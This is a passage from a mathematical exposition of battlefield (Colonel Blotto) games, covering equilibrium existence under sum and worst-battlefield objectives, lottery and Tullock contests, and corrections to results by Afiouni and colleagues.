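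The maximiser has one more unit overall, so the two surpluses add up to 1 as long as neither is negative. The maximiser gets more than 1 only when the minimiser wastes force by outnumbering the maximiser somewhere.

If the maximiser commits to an allocation, some battlefield has at least 1 of its units, and the minimiser can send its whole unit there without waste. Every allocation therefore guarantees the maximiser exactly 1, so the max-min value is 1. If the minimiser commits, the maximiser sends both units to the battlefield where the minimiser has less, and earns 2 minus that smaller amount. The minimiser does best to split evenly, so the min-max value is $\tfrac32$. Because these values differ, the game has no equilibrium in fixed allocations, and in any pair of them at least one player can gain $\tfrac14$ or more by switching.

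Afiouni and colleagues stop there, but an equilibrium is easy to find if the players may randomise. Suppose the maximiser tosses a coin to decide which battlefield gets both units. This earns $2-y$ or $1+y$ with equal probability, an average of $\tfrac32$ whatever the minimiser does. The minimiser's even split limits the maximiser to $\tfrac32$, so the two strategies are an equilibrium and the value is $\tfrac32$.

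The same game with indivisible soldiers completes the comparison:

| Soldiers | Allocations | Max-min value | Min-max value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indivisible | fixed | $1$ | $2$ |
| Indivisible | random | $\tfrac32$ | $\tfrac32$ |
| Divisible | fixed | $1$ | $\tfrac32$ |
| Divisible | random | $\tfrac32$ | $\tfrac32$ |

A minimiser with one indivisible soldier has to leave a battlefield empty, and a maximiser who knows which battlefield is empty earns 2 there. Being able to split the soldier helps a minimiser who must commit, but it makes no difference once both players can randomise, because the minimiser can toss a coin to decide where to send the soldier.

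### Only one player has soldiers

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when the minimiser has no soldiers to allocate. In the other example from Afiouni and colleagues, the maximiser divides 2 units between two battlefields, sending $s$ to the first. The second battlefield simply pays the force sent there, $2-s$. On the first, the players choose actions, and the maximiser's payoffs are:

| Maximiser \ Minimiser | Left | Right |
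|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $s^2$ | $2$ |
| **Bottom** | $0$ | $0$ |

The maximiser has no reason to play Bottom. With Top, the total payoff is $s^2 + 2 - s$ against Left and $4 - s$ against Right. The smaller of these is largest at $s = \sqrt2$, where they are equal, so the max-min value is $4-\sqrt2 \approx 2.59$.

If the minimiser plays Left with probability $q$, the payoff is $4-2q$ when the maximiser sends nothing to the first battlefield and $2+2q$ when the maximiser sends everything there. For any $q$, at least one of these is 3 or more. At $q = \tfrac12$ both are 3, and any $s$ in between earns less, so the min-max value is 3. The players' best replies form a cycle. Against Left, the maximiser sends everything to the first battlefield. The minimiser then prefers Right, the maximiser moves everything to the second battlefield, and the minimiser returns to Left.

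This game also has an equilibrium in which each player tosses a coin. The maximiser sends either 0 or 2 units to the first battlefield with equal probability, which averages 3 against Left (from 2 and 4) and 3 against Right (from 4 and 2). The minimiser chooses Left or Right with equal probability, and the value of the game is 3. Having to commit to one division leaves the maximiser worse off by $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$. Neither of the maximiser's two options splits a unit, so the same strategies are also an equilibrium when the maximiser has two indivisible soldiers.

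Both examples have an equilibrium when players can randomise, because the payoffs are continuous in the forces. A complete plan consists of an allocation and one action per battlefield. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so the set of plans is compact, and Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. This holds for every battlefield game with divisible soldiers, continuous payoffs and the sum objective, whether one player allocates soldiers or both do. Such a game can lack an equilibrium only when players must commit to one division. The game with 2 units against 1 has the same equilibrium strategies as Mazur's cubic example.

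### When an average allocation is just as good

In the game with 2 units against 1, only the maximiser needed to randomise. The payoff is convex in each player's allocation, so the payoff at the average of two allocations is never above the average of their payoffs. The minimiser can therefore replace any random allocation with its average without conceding more. The maximiser can lose by doing this. Choosing $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ with equal chances guarantees $\tfrac32$, but their average, $(1,1)$, guarantees only 1.

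The maximiser could commit to one allocation without losing anything if the payoff were concave in their allocation, because an average allocation would then earn at least the average payoff. Linear payoffs are the borderline case, and Afiouni and colleagues prove that a one-sided game with linear payoffs under the sum objective has an equilibrium with a fixed allocation. They state the result for a payoff of $c_i\sigma_i$ on battlefield $i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the number of soldiers the maximiser sends there and $c_i$ is a positive constant. If $c_i$ is strictly constant, the players' actions make no difference to the payoff, but the argument also works if $c_i$ depends on those actions.

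Let $c_i(a,b)$ be the payoff per unit of force when the maximiser plays $a$ and the minimiser plays $b$. Suppose the maximiser plays $a$ on battlefield $i$ with probability $\delta_i(a)$ and the minimiser plays $b$ with probability $\varepsilon_i(b)$. Multiply the maximiser's force by the probability of each action to get $z_i(a) = \sigma_i\,\delta_i(a)$. The total payoff is

$$\sum_i \sum_{a,b} z_i(a)\,\varepsilon_i(b)\,c_i(a,b),$$

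which is linear in $z$ and linear in $\varepsilon$. Any non-negative numbers $z_i(a)$ that add up to the maximiser's force correspond to an allocation with action probabilities, so the possible $z$ form a closed, bounded and convex set. Sion's theorem then gives an equilibrium.

The maximiser loses nothing by committing to one division. A random allocation produces random values of $z$, and replacing them with their averages leaves the payoff unchanged against every strategy of the minimiser. Suppose the maximiser is equally likely to send 3 units to a battlefield and play Top, or to send 1 unit and play Bottom. Sending 2 units every time and playing Top with probability $\tfrac34$ earns the same payoff.

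When payoffs are linear in force, the maximiser has no reason to divide its force. If battlefield $i$'s game has value $w_i$ with one unit of force, it has value $w_i\sigma_i$ with $\sigma_i$ units. The maximiser can therefore send everything to a battlefield with the highest $w_i$, and the minimiser can keep the maximiser from doing better by playing optimally on every battlefield.

Afiouni and colleagues try to explain in an appendix why their method fails for other payoffs under the sum objective. The Kneser–Fan theorem requires the payoff to be "concavelike" in the maximiser's strategy, which means that for any two strategies and any weights, some single strategy does at least as well as the weighted average against every strategy of the minimiser. In their supposed counterexample, the maximiser divides one unit between two battlefields, and the minimiser chooses whether the maximiser's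 payoff on each is the force there or zero. If the minimiser chooses the force with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, mixing $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally earns $\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)$. The single allocation $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ earns the same, although they argue that no allocation can match the mixture because it would need at least $\tfrac12$ on both battlefields, which they call impossible with one unit. The payoffs are also linear, so the game has an equilibrium.

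Their general claim is still correct, as their game with Left and Right shows. The coin toss earns 3 against either action. A single allocation earns 3 against Left only if $s$ is at least about 1.62, and against Right only if $s$ is at most 1, so no single allocation earns 3 against both.

They then infer that no equilibrium exists because the theorem does not apply, but the theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary. If we change the payoff of 2 in that game to 5, the condition still fails for the same two values of $s$, but the minimiser now always prefers Left, the maximiser sends everything to the first battlefield, and this is an equilibrium with value 4. Their non-existence results are still sound because they calculate the maximin and minimax values directly.

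### Lottery contests

In a lottery contest, sending more soldiers to a battlefield raises a player's chance of winning it but doesn't guarantee a win. A player who sends $x$ against an opponent's $y$ wins with probability $\tfrac{x}{x+y}$, and each wins with probability $\tfrac12$ if neither sends any. Lawrence Friedman analysed such contests in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (1958), on how firms should spread advertising over areas and media. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015) restates Friedman's result and extends it to any number of players. Under the sum objective, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which every player divides their force in proportion to the battlefields' values.

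For two players a short argument proves it. Let the values add up to 1, let the forces be $A$ and $B$, and suppose the minimiser sends $v_iB$ to battlefield $i$. The maximiser then expects

$$\sum_i v_i\,\frac{x_i}{x_i+v_iB} = \sum_i v_i\, g\!\left(\frac{x_i}{v_i}\right), \qquad g(t) = \frac{t}{t+B}.$$

The function $g$ is concave, so a weighted average of its values is at most its value at the weighted average, which is $g(A) = \tfrac{A}{A+B}$. The two are equal only if $\tfrac{x_i}{v_i}$ is the same on every battlefield. The proportional allocation is therefore the maximiser's only best reply to the minimiser's proportional allocation, even when random strategies are allowed. By symmetry, the same is true for the minimiser, so the two proportional allocations are an equilibrium. No other equilibrium exists, because equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so any other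 equilibrium strategy would also have to be a best reply to the opponent's proportional allocation.

This solves games that are unsolved under the winner-takes-all rule. With battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and forces of 1 and 0.7, the stronger player allocates $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, the weaker player allocates $(0.28, 0.21, 0.21)$, and the stronger player's share is $\tfrac{1}{1.7} \approx 0.59$. With three equal battlefields and forces of 1 and $\tfrac12$, the stronger player gets $\tfrac23$. Under the winner-takes-all rule with ties split, that game has value $\tfrac79$, but no strategy of the stronger player attains it.

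According to *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, Robson extended Friedman's results to contests in which one player has an advantage that multiplies their force. If each unit of the minimiser's force counts as $\alpha$ units, the argument above still works with $B$ replaced by $\alpha B$, and the allocations stay proportional to the values.

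The lottery game has a unique equilibrium in fixed allocations because its payoff is concave in a player's own force, as Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* by differentiating it twice. Each extra unit on a battlefield adds less than the one before, so spreading force is better than randomizing where it goes. Duffy and Matros instead attribute the equilibrium to the lottery making payoffs continuous, but the two games that needed a coin toss also have continuous payoffs. The lottery payoff is also not continuous everywhere, since if neither player has sent anything to a battlefield, the smallest amount raises a player's chance of winning it from $\tfrac12$ to 1.

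### Between the lottery and winner-takes-all

*A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game* (2012) describes a family of contest rules, due to the economist Gordon Tullock, that connects the lottery to the winner-takes-all rule. A player who sends $x$ against $y$ wins with probability

$$\frac{x^r}{x^r+y^r}.$$

The exponent $r$ is the contest's discriminatory power. At $r=0$ every battlefield is a coin toss, at $r=1$ it is a lottery, and as $r$ grows the larger force becomes almost certain to win. Xu and Zhou's *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* (2018) proves that an equilibrium in fixed allocations exists for any prizes and budgets if the exponent is at most 1 on every battlefield. It also constructs games that have no such equilibrium even though the exponent exceeds 1 on only one battlefield.

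The turning point is 1 because that is where the payoff stops being concave. If $r > 1$, extra force brings increasing returns until it reaches

$$x = y\left(\frac{r-1}{r+1}\right)^{1/r},$$

so a small force is mostly wasted and a player may do better to abandon a battlefield.

For example, let $r = 2$ on three equally valued battlefields, with forces of 1 and $\tfrac12$. In any equilibrium in fixed allocations, both players must send troops to every battlefield. If only one player left a battlefield empty, the other could win it with half as many troops and use the rest elsewhere. If both left it empty, either could win it with a tiny force. Each player must also get the same return from a little extra force on every battlefield. Comparing the two players' returns shows that the ratio of their forces is the same on every battlefield. Because the battlefields have equal value, the only possible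 equilibrium is for both players to split their forces evenly.

But the even split is not an equilibrium. It gives the weaker player $\tfrac15$ of the total, and that player can get $\tfrac{6}{25}$ by sending $\tfrac14$ to each of two battlefields and nothing to the third. When the forces are equal, the even split is still an equilibrium at $r=2$ but not at $r=3$, where abandoning one battlefield earns $\tfrac{18}{35}$, slightly more than the half that the even split earns.

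Duffy and Matros's version of the lottery game with a majority objective shows that the rule for combining battlefields also matters here. A player's chance of winning a majority involves products of the chances on single battlefields, so it need not be concave in the whole allocation. With three battlefields and no possible tie in the total, Duffy and Matros prove that there is a unique equilibrium in fixed allocations if neither budget is more than three times the other. With four, they prove this only for budget ratios up to about 1.22. The players no longer divide their forces in proportion to value. If five battlefields are worth 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and the budgets are equal, each player sends $\tfrac{7}{11}$ of their force to the big one, compared with $\tfrac37$ under the sum objective. The big battlefield decides the contest unless one player wins all four of the others.

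### When the opponent sees the allocation

A player who commits to one division may also have to reveal it to the opponent. In a lottery contest where the players agree on the values, this does not hurt the player, because the proportional allocation guarantees a payoff of at least $\tfrac{A}{A+B}$ against any reply.

If they disagree on the values, the equilibria are harder to describe. Let $v_i$ and $w_i$ be the values to the two players. Equal returns across battlefields now imply

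$$\frac{y_i}{x_i} = \theta\,\frac{w_i}{v_i}$$

for a single unknown number $\theta$, which the two budgets determine through one equation. Osório (2013), in *The lottery Blotto game*, reports a way to compute all equilibria in fixed allocations for any valuations. According to Liu and colleagues, however, nobody has found a closed formula, and Kim and co-authors gave an example with more than one equilibrium.

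Liu and colleagues study games in which one player, the leader, commits first and the other responds. The leader never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the leader can announce the equilibrium allocation and the follower has only one best reply to it. Their algorithm finds the leader's best commitment in polynomial time. This commitment coincides with the simultaneous equilibrium only when the two budgets are in a particular ratio. In some games where the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's is higher than that, both players gain from the leader moving first, and the leader's payoff can improve by an arbitrarily large factor.

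### One or a few allocations under winner-takes-all

Visible commitment hurts a player much more under the winner-takes-all rule. In Borel's game with three equal battlefields and equal forces, it reduces a player's guarantee from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac13$. Most players can prepare a few allocations but not a continuum of them. *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues, 2019) studies how much a player can guarantee with at most $c$ allocations, since each may take substantial preparation. The opponent may use any strategy and wins all ties.

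A single allocation guarantees a payoff of $u$ exactly when the opponent has too few soldiers to match it on any group of battlefields whose loss would leave the player with less than $u$. In one example, a player with five soldiers faces an opponent with two, on battlefields worth 10, 8, 7 and 5. The best single allocation of indivisible soldiers is $(2,2,1,0)$, which guarantees 15. To guarantee more, the player would have to stop the opponent from taking both the 10 and the 5, and from taking both the 8 and the 7. With indivisible soldiers, that requires at least three on each pair, for a total of six.

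Divisibility can matter a great deal to a player who must commit. If the player can split soldiers, the same force guarantees 20. Sending $1\tfrac14$ to each battlefield puts $2\tfrac12$ on every pair, so the opponent can take only one battlefield. No allocation guarantees more, because that would require more than 2 soldiers on the battlefield worth 10 and more than 2 on every pair of the other three. The second condition takes more than 3 on those three together, so the player would need more than 5 in total.

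Finding the best single allocation is also conceptually easier with divisible soldiers. The condition for guaranteeing $u$ is a list of linear inequalities, so the average of two allocations that guarantee $u$ also guarantees $u$. Averaging can lose the guarantee once a player randomizes between two allocations. Suppose both players have two units and there are two battlefields worth 1 each. Any single allocation wins nothing against an opponent who copies it, whereas a coin toss between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ wins one battlefield with probability at least $\tfrac12$. The lists $((2,0),(0,2))$ and $((0,2),(2,0))$ describe this same coin toss, but averaging them entry by entry gives $(1,1)$ in both positions, which wins nothing against $(1,1)$.

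Behnezhad and colleagues (2019) handle this by dividing the strategies into regions. Within a region, the order of the player's amounts on each battlefield is fixed, and averaging works again. For any fixed number of allocations, they can get within any chosen percentage of the best guarantee in polynomial time, whether the soldiers are divisible or indivisible.

They also consider a player who wants the best chance of reaching a target payoff, like a presidential candidate who needs 270 electoral votes. The probabilities then need care. Suppose the player has four soldiers against six, the battlefields are worth 5, 5, 5 and 10, and the target is 10. With four equally likely allocations, the player can guarantee reaching it with a probability of at most $\tfrac14$. The following mixture guarantees $\tfrac25$:

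| Allocation | Probability |
|---|---|
| $(0,0,0,4)$ | $\tfrac25$ |
| $(1,1,2,0)$ | $\tfrac15$ |
| $(1,2,1,0)$ | $\tfrac15$ |
| $(2,1,1,0)$ | $\tfrac15$ |

To defeat the first allocation, the opponent must send four soldiers to the last battlefield. The remaining two soldiers can defeat only one of the other three allocations.

In Borel's game with ties split equally, we can calculate how quickly extra allocations help. With three, a player can choose $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23,0)$ or $(\tfrac23,0,\tfrac13)$ with equal probability. The opponent's best reply sends slightly more than $\tfrac13$ to two battlefields and the rest to the third, which wins $\tfrac59$ of the total on average. The player is therefore guaranteed $\tfrac49$. Five equally likely allocations, measured in sixths of the force, do better:

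$$(0,4,2),\quad (1,2,3),\quad (2,0,4),\quad (3,3,0),\quad (4,1,1).$$

Each battlefield is equally likely to receive 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 sixths, and the guarantee is $\tfrac{7}{15}$. The same pattern works for any odd number $N$ of allocations and guarantees

$$\frac12 - \frac{1}{6N}.$$

With 17 allocations the shortfall is less than one percent of the total value. No finite number of allocations removes it, because every optimal strategy in this game distributes the force on each battlefield uniformly on $[0,\tfrac23]$.

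## What changes when only the worst battlefield counts?

Under the sum objective, a win on one battlefield makes up for a loss on another. Someone guarding several sites may not see it that way, since a strong defence at one gate is no help if intruders walk through the next. For such cases, Afiouni and colleagues study battlefield games with a worst-battlefield objective, where the total payoff is the smallest of the expected battlefield payoffs:

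$$U = \min_i \; \mathbb{E}[u_i].$$

The maximiser tries to improve the result on its worst battlefield, and the minimiser only needs one battlefield to go badly for the maximiser. Equilibria become rarer under this objective. When both players allocate soldiers, a game may have no equilibrium even if the soldiers are indivisible and the players can randomise.

### The smallest average and the average smallest

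The order of the minimum and the expectation in the formula matters. Suppose the maximiser has one indivisible soldier and two battlefields, and a battlefield's payoff is 1 if the soldier is there and 0 if not. If the maximiser chooses a battlefield by tossing a coin, the expected payoff on each is $\tfrac12$, so the smallest expected payoff is $\tfrac12$. But one battlefield is empty however the coin lands, so the expected smallest payoff is 0.

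The expected smallest payoff never exceeds the smallest expected payoff. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021), a paper on sharing out a limited supply, derives this from Jensen's inequality. The difference can be large. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) compare a decision-maker who divides a budget among $n$ recipients, learning their values one at a time, with a prophet who knows all the values in advance. They use fairness objectives that approach the minimum as a parameter grows. If the objective applies to expected payoffs, the decision-maker can always secure half of what the prophet gets. If it applies to the payoffs in each draw, the guaranteed fraction falls to $\tfrac1n$ when the parameter is above a threshold.

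The smallest expected payoff suits a defender who faces the same contest many times and wants every site to have a good record over the year. The expected smallest payoff is a better fit when a breach at even one site on a given day would be a disaster.

With indivisible soldiers, the game has an equilibrium when players are scored by the expected smallest payoff. Each pair of complete plans determines a smallest payoff, and the expected smallest payoff is the average of these numbers weighted by the players' probabilities, so von Neumann's theorem applies to the table of smallest payoffs. This argument does not cover the smallest expected payoff, which is not an average of table entries. In the example with one soldier, each of the two allocations earns 0, but choosing between them by a coin toss earns $\tfrac12$.

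The smallest expected payoff across battlefields is the minimum of functions that are linear in each player's probabilities, so it is concave in each player's probabilities. Minimax theorems allow the payoff to be concave in the maximiser's strategy, but here it is also concave in the minimiser's, where they need it to be convex or close to convex.

Concavity also changes how to check a strategy. Under the sum objective, testing it against single allocations is enough. When only the worst battlefield counts, this is still enough for the minimiser's replies, because the minimiser can pick a battlefield to attack and then the single allocation that does most damage there. For the maximiser's replies, mixtures must be tested too, because a mixture can raise the weakest battlefield when no single allocation does.

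### Two soldiers each on two battlefields

Afiouni and colleagues prove that an equilibrium can be missing with a game in which each player has two indivisible soldiers and two battlefields. If the maximiser has $k$ soldiers on a battlefield and the minimiser has $l$, it pays

$$\frac{k+1}{l+1}.$$

The players draw independently, so the expected payoff on a battlefield is the average of $k+1$ multiplied by the average of $\tfrac{1}{l+1}$. The maximiser has two soldiers, so its averages of $k+1$ on the two battlefields, $M_1$ and $M_2$, add up to 4.

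One of $M_1$ and $M_2$ is therefore at most 2. The minimiser can send both soldiers to that battlefield and hold the payoff there to at most $\tfrac23$. The allocation $(1,1)$ guarantees a payoff of at least $\tfrac23$ on each battlefield, so the max-min value is $\tfrac23$.

For the min-max value, Afiouni and colleagues give 0.8. The minimiser gets this by sending both soldiers to the second battlefield with probability 0.6 and one to each with probability 0.4. The average of $\tfrac1{l+1}$ is then 0.8 on the first battlefield and 0.4 on the second, and the maximiser's replies earn:

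| Maximiser's reply | First battlefield | Second battlefield | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,2)$ | $0.8$ | $1.2$ | $0.8$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $1.6$ | $0.8$ | $0.8$ |
| $(2,0)$ | $2.4$ | $0.4$ | $0.4$ |
| $(0,2)$ with probability $\tfrac23$, $(1,1)$ with probability $\tfrac13$ | $1.07$ | $1.07$ | $1.07$ |

The paper considers only the first three rows, although its maximiser may randomise. The last row shows that 0.8 is too low.

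The correct min-max value is 1. If the maximiser copies the minimiser's probabilities, the expected payoff on each battlefield is the average of $l+1$ times the average of $\tfrac{1}{l+1}$, which is at least 1. The minimiser therefore cannot hold the maximiser below 1. The allocation $(1,1)$ does hold the maximiser to 1. The payoffs on the two battlefields are then $\tfrac{M_1}2$ and $\tfrac{M_2}2$, which add up to 2, so the smaller is at most 1.

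The error doesn't affect the theorem. The correct values, $\tfrac23$ and 1, are further apart than the published ones, so the game has no equilibrium. For any pair of strategies, at least one player can gain $\tfrac16$ or more by switching.

If the total were the expected smallest payoff instead, the game would be a table with these entries:

| Maximiser \ Minimiser | $(0,2)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(2,0)$ |
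|---|---|---|---|
| **$(0,2)$** | $1$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac13$ |
| **$(1,1)$** | $\tfrac23$ | $1$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| **$(2,0)$** | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac12$ | $1$ |

The maximiser guarantees $\tfrac23$ by playing $(1,1)$. If the minimiser plays $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$ with probability $\tfrac12$ each, the expected payoff is at most $\tfrac23$ whatever the maximiser plays. These strategies are therefore an equilibrium with value $\tfrac23$.

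The same coin toss is a poor strategy under the worst-battlefield objective. Against $(1,1)$, each battlefield's payoff is $\tfrac23$ half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of $\tfrac43$. The minimiser always damages one battlefield, but not always the same one, so neither average falls as low as $\tfrac23$.

### Payoffs as lists, and what repetition changes

The gap in this game is an instance of a more general problem. In 1956 David Blackwell asked what a player can guarantee when the payoff is a list of numbers, such as one for each battlefield. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) explains the answer by comparing two conditions on a target set of lists. The first is that the player has one strategy that puts the payoff in the set against every opponent. The second, weaker condition is that the player has such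 a strategy for each strategy of the opponent, but may need a different one each time. When payoffs are single numbers and the target is "at least $c$", the minimax theorem makes the two conditions equivalent. For lists they can differ. In the paper's example, each player picks a number between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair of numbers, and the target is that the two be equal. A player who knows the opponent's number can match it, but no single number matches every choice the opponent could make.

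Under the worst-battlefield objective, a player tries to get at least $c$ on every battlefield. The max-min value is the largest $c$ that a single strategy can guarantee against every opposing strategy. The min-max value is the largest $c$ that the player can always reach by replying to the opponent's strategy. When each player has two soldiers, the max-min value is $\tfrac23$ and the min-max value is 1.

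Blackwell also proved that the difference disappears when the players repeat the game. If a player always has a reply whose list of payoffs lies in a given closed convex set, and can see the opponent's past choices, that player can make the long-run average of the lists approach the set. So a maximiser with two soldiers, who can guarantee only $\tfrac23$ in a single round, can bring the average payoff on each battlefield up to at least 1 over many rounds. The minimiser can hold the worse of the two averages to 1 by choosing $(1,1)$ in every round.

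### Divisible soldiers do not help

For divisible soldiers, Afiouni and colleagues reuse the game in which the maximiser has 2 units, the minimiser has 1, and the maximiser's payoff on each battlefield is its surplus there, or zero if it has none. When payoffs are summed across battlefields, this game has an equilibrium once the maximiser can toss a coin. When only the worst battlefield counts, it has no equilibrium, with or without the coin toss.

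Suppose first that each player chooses a single allocation. If the maximiser commits first, some battlefield has at most 1 of its units, so the minimiser can send a whole unit there and reduce the payoff to 0. The max-min value is therefore 0. If the minimiser commits first, the maximiser can always send $\tfrac12$ more than the minimiser to each battlefield and get a payoff of $\tfrac12$. No reply does better, because the two surpluses add up to 1 if neither is negative, and a battlefield without a surplus gives a payoff of 0. So the min-max value is $\tfrac12$.

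Afiouni and colleagues don't consider random allocations in this game, but both values are easy to find. If the maximiser randomises, the minimiser's best reply is still to send the whole unit to one battlefield. The maximiser's payoff on that battlefield is then only its excess over 1 unit there. The maximiser can have more than 1 unit on only one battlefield at a time, and the excess is at most 1, so the average excesses on the two battlefields add up to at most 1 and the smaller is at most $\tfrac12$. A coin toss between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ achieves this, so the max-min value is $\tfrac12$.

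Now let the minimiser randomise, and let $m$ be the average amount the minimiser sends to the first battlefield. The maximiser can send both units there with probability $\tfrac{1+m}{3}$ and otherwise send both to the second. Each battlefield then pays on average

$$\frac{(1+m)(2-m)}{3} = \frac{2 + m(1-m)}{3} \;\ge\; \frac23.$$

The minimiser can hold the maximiser to $\tfrac23$ by sending the whole unit to one battlefield. If the maximiser has $x$ units there, the payoff is $\max(x-1,0)$ on that battlefield and $2-x$ on the other. With a weight of $\tfrac23$ on the attacked battlefield and $\tfrac13$ on the other, the average payoff is $\tfrac{2-x}{3}$ if $x \le 1$ and $\tfrac x3$ if $x \ge 1$, which is at most $\tfrac23$ in both cases. The smaller of the two expected payoffs cannot exceed their weighted average, so it is also at most $\tfrac23$.

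| Allocations | Max-min value | Min-max value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (Afiouni and colleagues) | $0$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| Random (calculated above) | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac23$ |

When the maximiser commits first, randomising helps it as much as one might hope. But randomising also improves the maximiser's replies, so a gap of $\tfrac16$ remains. The optimal strategies in the second row send only whole units, and the values are the same if soldiers are indivisible.

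The gap between the max-min and min-max values is larger under the winner-takes-all rule. Suppose two equal armies meet on $n$ battlefields, each of which gives the maximiser 1 for a win, $\tfrac12$ for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the minimiser sends everything to one battlefield, the maximiser can at best tie there, and only by sending everything there too. The maximiser's probabilities of sending everything to each battlefield add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most $\tfrac1n$, and the max-min value is $\tfrac1{2n}$. The min-max value is $\tfrac12$, because a maximiser who copies the minimiser's probabilities expects $\tfrac12$ on every battlefield by symmetry, and the minimiser can hold the maximiser to $\tfrac12$ by sending everything to one battlefield. With three battlefields, the values are $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac12$, for both divisible and indivisible soldiers.

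Under the expected smallest payoff, the maximiser earns $\tfrac12$ if the two allocations are identical and nothing otherwise, because when equal armies are allocated differently, each player is behind on some battlefield. With ten indivisible soldiers on three battlefields there are 66 allocations. In equilibrium, both players choose each allocation with equal probability, and the value is $\tfrac1{132}$. With divisible soldiers, the minimiser can randomise so that the probability of a match is zero, and the value is 0. The game has an equilibrium in both cases.

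### When only the maximiser has soldiers

Afiouni and colleagues then turn to one-sided games, in which the minimiser has no soldiers and only chooses an action on each battlefield. These games are meant for security problems, where a defender allocates guards and an attacker chooses how to attack. With indivisible soldiers, they always have an equilibrium under the worst-battlefield objective.

The proof gives the minimiser an extra choice. The smallest of $n$ numbers is also the smallest weighted average of them, so

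$$\min_i \mathbb{E}[u_i] = \min_{w} \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}[u_i],$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. We can read $w_i$ as the probability that the minimiser attacks battlefield $i$. If the minimiser plays action $b$ there with probability $\varepsilon_i(b)$, then $r_i(b) = w_i\,\varepsilon_i(b)$ is the probability of attacking battlefield $i$ with action $b$. As before, let $p_{i,k,a}$ be the probability that the maximiser sends $k$ soldiers to battlefield $i$ and plays $a$ there. The total becomes

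$$\sum_i \sum_b \sum_{k,a} r_i(b)\, p_{i,k,a}\, u_i(a,b,k),$$

which is linear in $r$ and linear in $p$. Any probabilities $r_i(b)$ that add up to 1 are possible, so both players' sets are convex and compact, and Sion's theorem gives an equilibrium of this new game, with some value $V$.

The equilibrium carries over to the original game. The maximiser's strategy earns at least $V$ against every pair of a battlefield and an action, so no battlefield has an expected payoff below $V$. The minimiser recovers $w$ and $\varepsilon$ from $r$, choosing any action on battlefields where $w_i = 0$. Against these actions, the weighted average of the battlefield payoffs is at most $V$ whatever the maximiser does, so the smallest payoff is also at most $V$.

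A linear program finds the maximiser's strategy. It maximises a number $\lambda$ subject to

$$\lambda \le \sum_{k,a} p_{i,k,a}\, u_i(a,b,k) \quad \text{for every battlefield } i \text{ and action } b,$$

with $p$ taken from the network of allocations that also works for the sum objective. Its size grows only polynomially with the number of soldiers, battlefields and actions.

The same device fails when the minimiser also has soldiers. In the game with two soldiers each, the minimiser would like to pick a battlefield at random and send both soldiers there, which would hold the maximiser to an average of $\tfrac23$. But the objective compares averages, so the choice of battlefield cannot depend on where the soldiers went in each draw. If both battlefields have positive weight, the minimiser would need two soldiers on each with certainty, but has only two in total. This problem doesn't arise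 in one-sided games, because an action on one battlefield uses up nothing the minimiser needs on another.

### One-sided games with divisible soldiers

With divisible soldiers, Afiouni and colleagues again have the maximiser commit to one allocation. They give an example without an equilibrium in which the payoffs jump. The maximiser divides 2 units, sending $s$ to the first battlefield. The second battlefield pays $2-s$, and the first pays:

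| Maximiser \ Minimiser | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $1$ if $s<1$, otherwise $0$ | $0$ |
| **Bottom** | $0$ | $s^2$ if $s \ge 1$, otherwise $0$ |

Whatever $s$ is, one of the minimiser's actions reduces the first battlefield to 0, so the max-min value is 0. Suppose instead that the minimiser plays Left with probability $q$. The maximiser can earn $q$ by sending less than 1 unit to the first battlefield and playing Top. By sending $s \ge 1$ and playing Bottom, the maximiser earns the smaller of $s^2(1-q)$ and $2-s$, which is largest where the two are equal. The minimiser does best to make the maximiser indifferent between these plans, which requires

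$$q = 2-s = s^2(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s^3 - s^2 + s - 2 = 0.$$

The solution is $s \approx 1.353$ and $q \approx 0.647$, so the min-max value is about 0.647. As in other games with fixed allocations, there is no equilibrium only because randomising is banned. If the maximiser may randomise, they can send nothing to the first battlefield and play Top with probability 0.8, and send both units there and play Bottom with probability 0.2. This earns 0.8 on the first battlefield against either Left or Right, and 1.6 on the second. A minimiser who plays Left with probability 0.8 holds the first battlefield to 0.8, so these strategies form an equilibrium with value 0.8.

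Afiouni and colleagues conclude from their example that jumps in the payoffs prevent an equilibrium with a fixed allocation. They claim that one always exists when battlefield payoffs are continuous in the number of soldiers. They kept this claim in the version published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, but a small game shows that it is false.

The maximiser has one unit, sends $s$ of it to the first battlefield, and has no actions to choose on either battlefield. On the first battlefield, the minimiser chooses Left, for a payoff of $s^2$, or Right, for a payoff of $(1-s)^2$. Right might be a bombardment that does more damage the more crowded the position is. The second battlefield always has a payoff of 1, so it is never worse than the first.

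If the maximiser commits to $s$, the minimiser picks the smaller of $s^2$ and $(1-s)^2$. The best commitment is $s=\tfrac12$, and the max-min value is $\tfrac14$. If the minimiser plays Left with probability $q$, the payoff is

$$q s^2 + (1-q)(1-s)^2,$$

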